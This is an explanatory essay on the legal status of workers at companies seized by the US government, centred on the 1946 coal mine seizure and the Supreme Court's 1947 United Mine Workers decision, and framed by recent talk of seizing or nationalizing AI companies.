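# Whether staff of a government-seized company become federal employees

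## What a government seizure is and why the workers' status matters

When the United States government seizes a private company, whether its workers count as federal employees depends on the law in question. In the leading case, *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court treated coal miners at seized mines as government employees, which allowed a federal court to forbid their union to strike. The Court declined to say that they were government employees for every purpose. The regulations for running the mines stated that the miners were not federal employees under the statutes on federal employment. The two positions were consistent because they concerned different laws.

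### Seizure and its alternatives

In a seizure, the government takes possession and control of a business, usually temporarily, while the private owners keep title. The federal government did this often in the 1940s, mostly to end or prevent strikes. In *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, Willcox and Landis (1948) quote the 1946 order to the railroads, under which title "remains in the owners thereof," federal possession "is not exclusive," and the government asserts only as much control as its purpose requires. They considered temporary seizure the best compulsory remedy for a stoppage in an essential industry, partly because it interfered less with private enterprise than nationalization would.

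Nationalization means that the government takes ownership of a company, usually permanently. Schneier and Sanders (2026) use the word in the title of *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, but other writers apply it to almost any state control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can hide as much as it explains. Two milder measures in particular should be distinguished from nationalization.

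In a compelled contract, the government forces a company to deal with it, or to do so on terms the company has refused. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms of service. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended with the department labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the threat had succeeded, Anthropic would have had one customer on terms it disliked, but its engineers would still have worked for Anthropic.

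The other is a minority shareholding. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A shareholder with a minority of the votes does not ordinarily hire the staff or run the payroll, even when the shareholder is the Treasury.

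| | Who holds title | Who gives the orders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The private owners | The government, often through the old managers | The business usually meets the payroll; the government may owe the owners compensation |
| Nationalization | The government | Officials, or managers whom the government appoints | The government, as owner |
| Compelled contract | The private owners | The company's managers, within the terms imposed | The company pays its staff; the government pays for what it buys |
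| Minority shareholding | The company, with the government owning some of its shares | The company's board and managers | The company |

The seizure row is the least clear-cut, especially in its last column. The Pewee Coal Company, which ran a mine in Tennessee, sued the government over losses of $36,128.96 during a seizure from May to October 1943. The Supreme Court's 1951 decision, also on FindLaw, let the company recover $2,241.26 of that. This part came mainly from a wage increase under a decision of the War Labor Board, the wartime agency for labor disputes.

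Five justices agreed on that sum but not on the reason for it. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that a government which runs a business normally takes the profits and bears the losses, as a private owner would. He also referred to "the miners whom it employed," a phrase that treats the government as an employer for the purpose of counting costs. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, would have charged the government only with losses that its own acts had caused. The other four justices would have paid the company nothing. So no general rule on who bears the losses of a seized business won a majority.

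### Nominal and real seizures

The government's control over a seized company varies widely. A seizure may be nominal, with the same managers running the same payroll under a government notice, or real, with officials setting wages and directing the work.

Most wartime seizures were nominal. In the usual pattern described by Willcox and Landis, an executive order gave a cabinet secretary sweeping power to take and operate a plant and employ people there, but a later paragraph required him to let the existing management carry on "to the maximum degree possible." Often the company's own president became the operating manager, a private executive who runs the business for the government and whom the government can remove. A flag and placards went up, and a few officers appeared at the start.

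Pewee's mine shows how thin this could be. The government took it three more times between November 1943 and June 1947, and the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* sets out what changed. The company's president stayed in charge. He had to fly the flag, display a notice of government possession and give his workers certain extra benefits, which cost $4,145.48 over the three periods. Otherwise he ran the company largely as he saw fit. (It went on losing money, as it had every year since the mine opened.)

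Real seizures tended to follow defiance by the employer. If a company had refused to obey the War Labor Board, leaving its managers alone would have defeated the point, so the seizing agency carried out the board's orders itself. At some plants of the retailer Montgomery Ward, the agency also had authority to use the business's net operating income to pay workers the raises they had already missed. The government forcibly removed the company's head, Sewell Avery, from his Chicago office in April 1944.

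Many cases fall between these extremes. When the government seized the coal mines in 1946, the old managers stayed, but the government itself negotiated the miners' contract. In the 1952 steel seizure, the subject of another Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the government told the company presidents to run the mills as operating managers for the United States.

Courts have given nominal seizures more than nominal legal effects. In the 1951 Pewee case, Justice Black counted the flags and the placards reading "United States Property!" against the government, and would not assume that a seizure carried out with so much ceremony was a sham. The Court of Claims later considered the control that the government "exercised or could have exercised," so on its reasoning even an unused power counts.

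A seizure can be a bad deal for workers, and the clearest example in Willcox and Landis is the railroad seizure of May 1948. The Army took over the railroads on paper, but the companies kept managing them and could still pay dividends. The employees kept their existing terms and all their usual union rights except the right to strike. Judge T. Alan Goldsborough granted an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and found that the United States had become the workers' employer. The unions' leaders answered that, if so, the government should act like an employer by taking the railroads' revenues, as it had taken their employees, and bargaining over wages. The government left wages to private negotiation.

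Willcox and Landis thought the unions had a point. In their view, a seizure that stops a strike while the owners keep the profits favors the owners, and they wanted future seizures to put an outside official in charge and send the profits to the government. They also recognized that no statute can keep a seized plant open if enough of its workers or managers refuse to turn up.

### Two bodies of law

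Private employees in the United States work mainly under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects their right to organize, to bargain collectively and to take concerted action, such as a strike. The Act excludes supervisors, which could matter to senior researchers who direct a team. It also excludes employees of the United States and of any corporation that the government wholly owns.

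That last exclusion means that if a seizure made the United States the employer under this Act, the staff would lose the Act's protection altogether. In wartime practice, however, workers at seized plants kept their rights under the Act, though they could not use them to interrupt production.

Different rules apply to federal employees from the first day. They are hired by appointment, and statutes govern their pay. They may join unions and bargain, but under a separate law. Its opening section, published by GovInfo, declares that unions and collective bargaining in the civil service are in the public interest, and promises procedures suited to "the special requirements and needs of the Government." Federal employees may not strike, and the U.S. Code's *Loyalty and striking* (2022) bars anyone who takes part in a strike against the government from holding a federal position. Under OpenJurist's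 *5 USC 3333*, new appointees must generally swear to their compliance in an affidavit within 60 days.

A seizure order by itself supplies neither an appointment nor an affidavit, so workers at companies seized in the 1940s were treated partly as private employees and partly as government employees. Willcox and Landis found a fairly consistent pattern across the wartime orders: Social Security and workers' compensation continued as under private management, nobody gained civil service status, and strikes and slowdowns were prohibited. They defended this mixture on practical grounds, arguing that it would have been absurd to move a whole workforce onto a government pension plan for a few months and then move it back. They called the result a "dual character" and pointed out that the law accepts this elsewhere, as with marriage, which is both a contract and a status.

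### The Norris-LaGuardia Act

Private workers' second protection is the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which bars federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes. Under the act's text on GovInfo, a court may not prohibit people involved in such a dispute from stopping work or leaving their jobs, joining a union, paying strike benefits, publicizing the dispute without fraud or violence, assembling peaceably, or agreeing with one another to do any of these things. The protection applies to people acting "whether singly or in concert." A separate section makes "yellow-dog" contracts, in which a worker promises not to join a union, unenforceable in federal court.

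The Act limits judges' power to issue injunctions against strikes. It does not make every strike lawful or guarantee a striker's job. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who disagreed with the majority in the 1947 mine workers' case about how far the Act reached, wrote that it deals with the power of the courts and not with the rights of the parties. A judge can still issue some injunctions, but only after making specific findings, including that the public officers responsible for protecting the complainant's property cannot or will not do so.

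The injunction had been a powerful tool for the government itself. In 1894 the American Railway Union, under its president Eugene Debs, joined the strike against the Pullman company, which built railroad cars. The government obtained an injunction ordering the strikers back to work. Debs kept the strike going and was convicted of contempt for disobeying the order. In 1895 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction, relying on federal power over interstate commerce and the mails.

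The railway shopmen, who maintained and repaired trains, also faced an injunction in 1922. According to the encyclopedia entry *Railway Shopmen's Strike*, a union department with 400,000 members walked out on July 1 over decisions of the federal labor board and the railroads' unpunished violations of the law. President Harding tried to mediate and failed. On September 1 his attorney general, Harry Daugherty, obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that a court can issue before a full hearing. It barred the strikers and their union officers from interfering with railroad operations, and the judge replaced it with a longer injunction later that month. The October settlement largely favored the railroads. TIME's *Thou shalt not* reported the following year that the court had made the injunction permanent, by which time many of the men were back at work.

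Frankfurter wrote that injunctions of this kind, which the government had won by pleading a public emergency, gave "the most powerful momentum" to the 1932 Act. The Senate passed the Act 75 to 5 and the House 363 to 13. The House also rejected an amendment by Representative Beck of Pennsylvania to preserve the government's right to intervene by injunction in private labor disputes. Even the 1947 majority, which ruled for the government, accepted that Congress had meant to end such intervention.

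But in 1894 and 1922 the strikers worked for private railroads, and the government went to court as an outsider. A seizure lets the government go to court as the workers' employer. If the judge agrees that it is, the government can ask for the kind of order Congress had tried to stop it from getting, and the workers' main defense is to show that they still work for someone else.

### What a researcher would ask

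Suppose the government seized an AI company tomorrow. A researcher there would want to know three things.

When a government seizes a company, the question of who employs a worker there affects who owes the salary, who can dismiss the worker and which benefits continue. The employer may not be the same for all three purposes. A notice on the door does very little to settle who the employer is. The text of the seizure order matters more, as does any appointment the worker later accepts.

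Private employees generally may strike and federal employees may not, but the miners and railroad workers lost that right without entering the civil service.

The wartime rules banned strikes at seized plants but still assured each worker the right to quit. Willcox and Landis thought that right was beyond question, but they were writing about individuals. If forty researchers resigned on the same morning over the same grievance, a government lawyer would probably call it a strike.

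## The 1946 coal seizure and the terms on which the miners worked

In 1946 about 400,000 miners dug the country's bituminous (soft) coal, which fueled most of its trains and steel mills. Their union, the United Mine Workers of America, followed a rule of "no contract, no work." When their contract with the mine owners expired on March 31 without a new one, the miners stopped work. The two sides disagreed mainly over the union's demands for an enforceable safety code and a welfare fund. On May 21 President Truman ordered the government to seize the mines.

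Four documents then governed the miners' work: a wartime statute, Truman's order, a contract between the government and the union, and a set of regulations for running the mines. Lawyers later cited all four in arguing over who employed the miners, and parts of the documents supported each side.

### The statute and the seizure order

President Truman seized the mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith-Connally Act, which Congress had passed over President Roosevelt's veto in 1943. Section 3 let the president seize a plant, mine or other facility if he found that a strike or other labor disturbance threatened its operation and that a stoppage would unduly impede the war effort. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted in the Supreme Court's 1947 opinion that the power to seize would end when hostilities ended, and the power to operate six months later. Both powers were still in force in May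 1946 because, although the fighting had ended about nine months earlier, Truman did not proclaim the end of hostilities until December 31.

Section 5 governed changes in pay. Judge Clark explained the process in *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. United Mine Workers* (1946), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington. The agency running a seized mine applied to the National War Labor Board or, by 1946, to its successor, the National Wage Stabilization Board. The board could order any change in wages or conditions that it considered fair, reasonable and consistent with federal law, and the agency had to make the change once the president approved it. This would be a strange way to set a private wage, since the owner had no say. It also differed from how the government paid its civil servants, whose pay was set by statute.

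In Executive Order 9728 (Truman Library, *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*), Truman directed Interior Secretary Julius Krug to run the mines on the terms of employment already in force. Krug could negotiate with the employees' representatives and then apply to the wage board for changes, but only for the period of government operation. He was to maintain customary working conditions and grievance procedures. Miners could still belong to a union, bargain collectively and take concerted action, so long as they did "not interfere with the operations of the mines," as a strike would.

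The order mentions "the employees" and "all employees working at such mines" but never specifies whose employees they were.

Krug took possession of the mines on May 22, according to a later Truman order at the Truman Library. He was supposed to return each mine within sixty days after it regained its former productive efficiency, but government operation lasted thirteen months, according to Brinley's history thesis, *Government and labor* (1967).

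### The Krug-Lewis agreement

Krug and the union's president, John L. Lewis, signed a contract at the White House on May 29, with Truman present. According to the *Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark* (1947), which Clark delivered to the Supreme Court, the wage board and the president completed the section 5 procedure by approving the new terms on May 31, and the miners went back to work. The mine owners were not parties to the contract, and the day after the signing they protested to Krug that it was unfair and ruinous.

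The full text of the agreement is in Wieck's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (1947), a documented chronology from the Russell Sage Foundation. Every miner got $1.85 more a day, backdated to May 22, and time and a half for a sixth consecutive day of work. A miner with a full year's service got $100 in vacation pay. The operating managers had to pay five cents for each ton of coal into a new welfare and retirement fund. Krug and Lewis would each appoint one trustee, and those two would choose a third. What miners already paid from their wages for doctors and hospitals would go into a separate medical fund, under trustees appointed by Lewis.

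Under the safety terms, the government promised to put a federal safety code into effect. A union committee at each mine could require the manager to withdraw the men from an area where it believed they were in immediate danger, though Krug could cancel or limit that authority if the committee misused it.

Employers and unions normally bargain over these matters, a point Vinson later used against the union. The government also kept bargaining after May. On June 12 it agreed with the union to shorten that summer's vacation to four days so that the mines could produce more coal. It negotiated separately with a union of supervisors and clerks.

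The Jones & Laughlin steel company, which owned four of the seized mines, challenged the government's agreement with the supervisors at those mines and lost. Judge Clark held that the government, as operator, stood on "an equal footing" with the company and could recognize any union the company could have recognized. This put the government in the employer's place in bargaining. But the court was deciding whether Krug could change the supervisors' terms while he held the mines, and it did not consider whether the supervisors had become federal employees under any statute.

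Other parts of the Krug-Lewis agreement look much more like private employment. Krug agreed to direct every operating manager to cover the miners under their state's workers' compensation and occupational disease laws, even where those laws left coverage optional. A manager who refused could lose his post. Krug also agreed to follow the decisions of the National Labor Relations Board on the status and bargaining rights of foremen and clerks. The board administers the National Labor Relations Act, which excludes employees of the United States, so this promise might suggest that the foremen and clerks were not federal employees. It is weak evidence, though, because an employer outside the Act can still choose to follow the board's decisions.

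Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's chronology, thought the federal administrator had become "a kind of chief personnel manager" for the whole industry, with the owners' authority over policy always in the background. Her description fits the contract well, because Krug settled the miners' terms with their union, while the companies' managers carried them out and paid for them from the business.

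### The regulations and section 23

Krug's title under the seizure was Coal Mines Administrator. He delegated the work to Vice Admiral Ben Moreell and later to Captain N. H. Collisson, also of the Navy. The Administrator's revised regulations, dated July 8, 1946, kept the private managers on as operating managers but let him remove them at his discretion.

The regulations left the mines' earnings and liabilities with the companies. The companies still owed federal, state and local taxes, and people could still sue them. A miner with a claim for unpaid wages would presumably have sued the company that owned the mine, even though Krug had fixed the wage. Judge Clark pointed out that a company that disliked the arrangement could withdraw from it and claim just compensation for the seizure instead.

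Section 23 of the regulations, which Vinson quoted in a footnote, set out the status of the mines' personnel. All of them, "both officers and employees," were to be considered as called upon by Truman's order "to serve the Government of the United States." But nothing in the regulations was to be read as recognizing them as federal officers and employees "within the meaning of the statutes relating to Federal employment."

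The call to serve is something of a legal fiction. None of the eight paragraphs in Truman's order calls on the miners to do anything, and the instructions are all to Krug, the secretary of war and the federal agencies. The Administrator added the call himself by declaring how people should understand the order. Presumably he wanted to make plain that anyone who stopped work would now be doing so against the government. The call covered company executives as well as miners, and it gave none of them a federal appointment or salary.

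The denial that follows it is narrower than it looks. It limits what a reader can infer from the regulations, so the miners could still have been government employees for some other reason, such as the effect of the 1943 Act or the contract with Krug. It also concerns only the statutes on federal employment. A miner could not have used section 23 to claim a federal pension or civil service protections, but the Supreme Court's majority still treated him as the government's employee in the injunction case.

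The Administrator did not explicitly write that the miners remained employees of the coal companies. An explicit statement would have been much harder for the government to get around.

### From Lewis's letter to the strike

The first disputes were about money. In June the union objected to the Administrator's ruling on vacation pay for miners who had changed employers during the year. By October it was also disputing how the managers calculated their payments to the welfare fund. The union's convention voted that month to reopen the contract and seek higher wages and other improvements. Krug met Lewis on October 19 and refused to give way on vacation pay or the welfare fund payments.

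On October 21 Lewis wrote to Krug that the government's "unilateral misinterpretations" amounted to a breach of the agreement. He called for a conference on November 1 to negotiate new wages, hours and practices. He based this on section 15 of the miners' 1945 contract with the owners, which set out a timetable for ending it:

- Either side could give ten days' written notice that it wanted a conference, and the other side had to attend.
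- Fifteen days after the conference began, either side could give written notice ending the contract.
- The contract then ended five days after the other side received the notice.

A conference that opened on November 1 would therefore let the miners out of their contract by about November 20.

It was open to dispute whether section 15 still applied, because the Krug-Lewis agreement kept the terms of the 1945 contract except where it amended or supplemented them, and it didn't mention section 15. The government argued that the new agreement covered "the period of Government possession," and that this fixed its duration, so neither side could end it sooner. Lewis had said something very similar when he signed the agreement in May, telling a newsreel audience that it settled "for the period of Government operation all the questions at issue."

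The government also had trouble keeping to one view. Wieck records that on October 29, a week before the congressional elections, the attorney general agreed with Lewis that the miners had a right to ask to reopen the contract. The mine owners said they were shocked, and Krug's office reportedly disagreed. By November 15 the attorney general had given Krug a formal opinion that the union had no power to terminate the contract. The two opinions may be compatible, since a right to ask for new terms is much weaker than a right to cancel the old ones, but the October opinion understandably encouraged Lewis.

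The conference opened on November 1 while Krug was away in the West, and it made little progress. The union did not present specific proposals until Krug joined on November 11. Attorney General Clark said the proposals would have added about $300 million a year to the cost of coal.

Krug replied on November 14 that proposals "of such a fundamental nature" should go to the mine owners, because the government was "only the interim custodian" of the mines. He offered to keep the existing contract in force for up to two months while the union and the owners negotiated. If they had not agreed by January 16, he would return the mines anyway. The government also told the union that it could apply to the wage board under section 5, but the union neither negotiated with the owners nor applied to the board.

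Lewis gave notice on November 15 that the contract would end at midnight on November 20. Krug answered the same day that Lewis had no power to end it. Lewis still sent copies of his notice to the union's members for their "official information." Under the rule of no contract, no work, they could be expected to take it as a call to strike. On November 17 the Administrator ordered the operating manager at every mine to keep it open and to post notices asking the men to stay on the job.

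The next day the government sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to declare that the union could not end the contract on its own and to prevent a strike in the meantime. Judge Goldsborough immediately issued a temporary restraining order without notifying the union. The order prohibited Lewis and the union from keeping the termination notice in effect and from encouraging the miners to stop work. It did not require individual miners to work.

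By November 19 about 80,000 miners in nine states had already walked out, and by midnight on November 20 the strike had shut the mines that produced most of the country's soft coal. The government began contempt proceedings on November 21. In December the lawyers agreed to postpone the question that had started the lawsuit, whether Lewis could end the contract, until the Supreme Court had dealt with the contempt case. The union withdrew its notice the following March.

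### Conflicting accounts of who employed the miners

In his letter of November 15, Lewis rejected Krug's suggestion that he talk to the mine owners. He called the owners "strangers to the Krug-Lewis Agreement" and his own 400,000 members "men who now serve the Government of the United States." That sentence did his side the most harm, and its wording is very close to section 23 of the regulations. It suited Lewis at the time because he wanted to bargain with the government, but in September his position had been that the union would prefer a contract with the owners.

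Eleven days after the letter, the union's lawyers challenged the restraining order under the Norris-LaGuardia Act. They then argued that the miners were not federal employees and that the government was not exercising a sovereign function in running the mines. They cited the regulations that kept the private managers in their posts and left the earnings, taxes and lawsuits with the companies. Vinson answered by quoting Lewis's letter.

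The government had also reversed itself. In May it had settled wages, welfare and safety with the union over the owners' objections. In November, when the union wanted more, Krug presented the government as a caretaker and referred the miners to the owners. Four days later the government was in court to enforce the May contract as a party to it, and in January Attorney General Clark told the Supreme Court that it had taken the mines "in its sovereign capacity." Clark also told the justices that the miners' wages and hours were not at issue, though in the same speech he put the cost of their demands at $300 million.

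Neither Lewis's words nor Krug's settle whether the miners were federal employees. Lewis wrote that the miners served the government, which is looser than saying that it employed them, and he was arguing about who should negotiate with the union. Krug's description of himself as a custodian is only a weak admission that the government was not the employer, since a court-appointed receiver also holds a business temporarily and may still hire and pay its workers. It is more awkward for the government that Krug used this description to refer the miners to someone else with their wage demand, because an employer may refuse such a demand but does not ordinarily redirect it.

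## The Supreme Court's 1947 ruling on whose employees the miners were

Judge Goldsborough rejected the union's argument based on the Norris-LaGuardia Act on November 29, 1946, then tried Lewis and the union for contempt. The government called eight witnesses and the defense called none. Goldsborough found both defendants guilty on December 3, and the next day he fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court, heard argument on January 14, 1947, and ruled mainly for the government on March 6.

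The union argued that the Act protected even the government's own employees, and that the miners were not government employees. Either argument would have defeated the injunction, but Chief Justice Vinson, writing for the Court, rejected both.

### The Act and the government's own employees

Vinson accepted that the Act would probably have blocked the injunction if a private employer had sued over the same dispute. The Act has no express exception for the United States, so he needed another reason to allow the government's injunction.

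Vinson started with an old rule that a statute taking away existing rights in general terms does not bind the government unless it names the government. Courts had earlier called this only a guide to interpretation, and he did not rely on it alone. But he thought that Congress knew the rule in 1932 and would have named the United States if it had meant the statute to bind the government.

Vinson found more support in the Act's wording. Its statement of policy contrasts the "individual unorganized worker" with property owners who combine in corporations, a contrast he thought did not fit the government and its staff. The Act covers disputes between "persons" in the same industry, trade, craft or occupation, or with similar economic ties. In ordinary usage a government is not a person, and Congress had expressly extended the word to corporations and associations without mentioning governments.

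Vinson also pointed to the finding required for an injunction, that public officers cannot or will not protect the complainant's property. If federal employees threatened federal property, those officers would include the armed forces. Once the armed forces had failed, he wrote, an injunction would be "a meaningless form."

The 1932 debates were more awkward for Vinson. Representative Blanton of Texas proposed an exception for cases "where the United States Government is the petitioner," and the House rejected it by 125 votes to 21. But before the vote, Fiorello LaGuardia, the bill's sponsor in the House, had told Blanton that he could not see how the United States came under the bill. Vinson took this to mean that LaGuardia thought the exception unnecessary. Representative Michener, who sat with LaGuardia on the committee that reported the bill, had also said that it did not attempt to legislate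 about government employees.

Justice Frankfurter drew the opposite conclusion from the same Act and debates. He thought Congress had withdrawn the courts' power over a type of dispute, whoever the parties were. The Act's definition of a labor dispute covers any controversy over terms of employment, whether or not the two sides are employer and employee. He also argued that if a statute had to name the government to limit its remedies, as the old rule required, the government could still get an injunction like the one against Debs in 1894. Vinson himself agreed that Congress had meant to end such injunctions.

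Frankfurter also noticed that when Blanton next asked about unions in the army and navy, LaGuardia replied that the army and navy were not in "a trade, craft, or occupation." If LaGuardia had believed that the Act never applied to the government, he could have said so.

Frankfurter seems right about the rule. Vinson applied it when the government was the employer but not when the government was an outsider, a distinction the rule doesn't contain. But Vinson had better reason to doubt that the Congress of 1932 had meant to give civil servants new protection. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas observed that Congress had never set its employees' wages by collective bargaining, and even Frankfurter conceded that Michener might have expected an injunction against, say, Treasury employees. Much therefore depended on how closely the miners resembled Treasury employees.

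### "For the purposes of this case"

Vinson asked whether, "for the purposes of this case," the incidents of the miners' relationship with the government were those of an employer and its employees. The incidents of a relationship are the practical rights and powers that go with it, such as the power to set pay. Because he declined to ask whether the miners were federal employees "for every purpose which might be conceived," he could leave in place the denial of federal employment in section 23 of the mine regulations.

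Vinson's evidence began with the 1943 Act, which he read as making a seized mine a government facility, for purposes of production and operation, as completely as if the government owned it. He cited the bill's sponsor, Senator Connally, who had told the Senate that a seized plant was the government's "just as much as if we had a fee simple title to it," meaning full ownership. The Act also made it a crime to instigate a strike at a seized facility and set up a procedure for changing the workers' pay.

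On the terms of work, Vinson noted that the government alone had signed the Krug-Lewis agreement with the union, and that it had agreed to many things the mine owners had fought. He wrote that it had "substituted itself for the private employer" in collective bargaining. The union had also treated the government as the employer, since its members would not work without a contract and had gone to work under this one.

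The private managers still ran the mines from day to day, but the Administrator could remove them, so Vinson found that the government had kept "ultimate control."

The union also argued that running coal mines was not a sovereign function, and so fell outside any exception for the government. Vinson replied by citing Truman's finding that the coal was indispensable to the national economy, and wrote that it would be difficult to conceive of a more vital function. This is his least convincing point, because a president who seizes an industry in an emergency will nearly always have made such a finding, so the government would hardly ever fail the test.

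A better argument for the union was that, under the regulations, the companies kept the mines' earnings and bore their liabilities, which would be odd if the government were the employer. Vinson wrote that the regulations were the Administrator's attempt to define the powers and obligations of the government and the private operators. He gave no opinion on whether they were valid, and found that they had "little persuasive weight" on the relationship between the government and the miners.

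He did not explain further, but presumably he reasoned that a financial arrangement between the government and the owners does not change who sets a miner's wage. The miner got the same raise whichever account it came from. One counterargument is that employers ordinarily resist raises because they have to pay them, and in May 1946 the government had been bargaining largely with the companies' money.

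### How the justices voted

The Court decided the Norris-LaGuardia question by five votes to four, but reference works often report the vote as seven to two. The encyclopedia entry *United Mine Workers v. United States* and a research guide from EBSCO both make this error. McKinney (1947), an angry article published the same month, correctly reports a vote of seven to two on the contempt conviction and five to four on the Act.

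| Question | For the government | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Act leave the court free to issue the injunction? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Black, Douglas | Frankfurter, Jackson, Murphy, Rutledge |
| Were Lewis and the union in contempt? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Black, Douglas, Frankfurter, Jackson | Murphy, Rutledge |
| Did they have to obey the order even if the Act barred it? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson | Murphy, Rutledge (Black and Douglas did not decide) |
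| Should they pay unconditional fines as punishment? | Vinson, Reed, Burton, Frankfurter, Jackson | Black, Douglas, Murphy, Rutledge |

The confusion probably comes from Frankfurter and Robert Jackson, who thought the Act barred the injunction but still voted to uphold the contempt judgments. Jackson never explained his vote on the Act, which is recorded in a single sentence at the end of Vinson's opinion. The Harvard Crimson's *Clark Attacks Lewis Evasion of Federal* reports that during oral argument he tartly suggested the Court was trying to psychoanalyze Congress instead of interpreting the law. He may have thought the text was clear enough without the congressional debates, but one remark from the bench is weak evidence of that.

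The government kept its injunction by one vote, so it needed the votes of Black and Douglas, who attached a condition to their support.

### Rival accounts of the miners' status

Black and Douglas went further than Vinson on the miners' status. They had "no doubt" that the takeover had made the miners government employees, and they did not limit this conclusion to the purposes of the case. They thought the continued use of private managers made no difference, because the government could take back any control it had delegated.

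They would have held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act barred the suit if the government had only pretended to take over the mines. "Anything less than full and complete Government operation for its own account," they wrote, would amount to seeking an injunction for the benefit of the private employers. They acknowledged that the regulations seemed to suggest the government was not operating the mines for its own account, but they read the 1943 Act and Truman's order as establishing that it was "as a matter of law."

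Frankfurter called the miners' relation to the government "a hybrid one." Their position differed from that of workers at plants the government had not seized, but also from that of Treasury clerks, because the miners' wages, hours and vacations were set by collective bargaining. The nearest comparison he found was receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a troubled business. Under Secretary Patterson had made the same comparison at a Senate hearing on an earlier seizure bill.

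In a limited sense, the staff of a business in federal receivership work for the United States, because a federal officer controls the business. Yet Frankfurter said that injunctions against workers on railroads in receivership were among the chief abuses that had led to the 1932 Act. If the Act protected those workers, he saw no reason why it should not protect workers at a business run by the interior secretary. Vinson did not answer this argument in his opinion.

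Justice Frank Murphy argued that the miners "remained private employees despite the temporary gloss of Government possession," but he did not think the case depended on their status. The dispute between the miners and the mine owners had caused the seizure and was still going on. He wrote that the government itself had confirmed this by refusing to negotiate over the union's demands and referring the union to the owners. He considered an injunction in a private labor dispute unlawful no matter who asked for it.

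Justice Wiley Rutledge, whose dissent Murphy joined, objected to terms, "none of which appear in the statute," such as "governmental employee" and "employee ... for the purposes of this case." He thought judges should not use them to add a remedy. Congress could give the government control of a plant without also giving it injunctions against the workers, and private employers already had control without injunctions.

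Rutledge was correct that the Norris-LaGuardia Act has no express exception for the government's own employees, and that the 1943 Act does not declare that workers at seized plants become federal employees. Vinson had to infer both the exception and the miners' status as federal employees, and the ruling fails if either inference is wrong.

### The injunction that Congress left out in 1943

Frankfurter and Rutledge also argued that Congress had considered letting the government get injunctions at seized plants when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act, and had refused. This argument did not depend on whose employees the miners were.

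Connally's bill came out of committee with a power of seizure but no provision for injunctions. On the Senate floor he proposed a section letting district courts restrain violations, and he accepted Senator Wagner's amendment limiting it to suits by the attorney general. Senator Vandenberg asked him whether the criminal penalties were enough on their own. Connally wanted to keep the section but admitted that the bill would not be "very seriously crippled" without it. The Senate struck the section out.

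The House then passed a version that allowed injunctions against strikes at privately run plants but did not provide for them at seized ones. The final Act followed the Senate and did not authorize injunctions. When the bill returned to the Senate floor, Senator Thomas of Utah asked for a firm assurance that it would not reopen the district courts to labor disputes, and Connally gave him one. Frankfurter wrote that the majority's reading meant "that voting down the amendment had the same effect as voting it up."

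He also cited more recent evidence from the railroad strike of May 1946, when President Truman and the attorney general asked Congress for new powers, including injunctions against violations of the 1943 Act. Nobody in the debates that followed suggested that the government already had this remedy. The bill never became law, but six months later the government obtained such an injunction.

Vinson replied that remarks made in 1943 could not change what Congress had meant in 1932. Some of the senators had not been in office then, and none had sat on the committee that reported the Norris-LaGuardia bill. The House had never debated injunctions at seized plants, so he would not treat the Senate's vote as a decision by Congress. In a footnote he added that the government had sued over its rights under a contract, not to enforce the 1943 Act. He did not discuss the 1946 bill.

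The footnote has some merit, since the lawsuit did concern whether Lewis could end the contract. But the restraining order also prohibited the union from "coercing, instigating, inducing, or encouraging" the miners to interfere with the mines by a strike or slowdown, wording very close to that of the criminal section of the 1943 Act. In practice, the judge was using the order to enforce that section, a method the Senate had voted down.

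Rutledge added that War Labor Board cases had led to 36 seizures between June 1943 and August 1945. As far as he knew, the government had not obtained a labor injunction in any seizure before this one. It may simply never have needed one, since workers lost about 13.5 million days to strikes in 1943, compared with 113 million days lost to work stoppages in 1946. The dissenters had the stronger case on the legislative history as a whole.

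### Whether seizure could become a way to break strikes

Murphy warned that a future government could use seizure "as a subterfuge for breaking any or all strikes in private industries." Employers facing a strike would ask the government to take their plants. The government would then get a restraining order on the theory that the strikers were its own employees, and return the plants once the strike had collapsed. Murphy wrote that this was "essentially" what had happened in this case.

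The facts of 1946 only partly fit Murphy's description. The government did not act as the owners' agent in May, when it gave the miners a contract that the owners called ruinous, and it still held the mines when the Court ruled. But by November it was sending the union back to the owners with its wage demands while asking a judge to stop the strike, which is much closer to what Murphy feared.

Black and Douglas's condition seems to answer him. Their two votes and those of the four justices who already thought the injunction unlawful would have made a majority against the government in any seizure the two considered a pretense. The strength of that protection depends on how they would have recognized a pretense. They required full government operation on the government's own account, but found that the coal seizure met this standard even though the regulations left the earnings and losses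 with the companies. Under that approach, a government could pass the test by taking complete legal powers and using very few of them.

Murphy's warning also applies to genuine seizures, because they can break a strike and leave the owners better off, as the railroad unions complained in 1948.

The 1951 *Pewee* decision is one way to check whether the government really ran the mines at its own risk. It concerned the 1943 seizure, but the U.S. Supreme Court considered the relevant orders substantially the same as those of 1946. The company recovered about 6 percent of its operating loss. That figure somewhat understates its case, because the company did not ask the justices to review the rest of the loss, and they never ruled on whether it could have recovered more.

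The justices divided very differently in 1951. Black kept to his earlier position, reasoning that it followed "almost as a matter of course" from the mine workers' case that the government had gone into the mining business. Douglas joined him, as did Frankfurter and Jackson, who had both voted against the injunction in 1947. They may have felt that the government should bear an employer's costs because it had won an employer's power over the miners.

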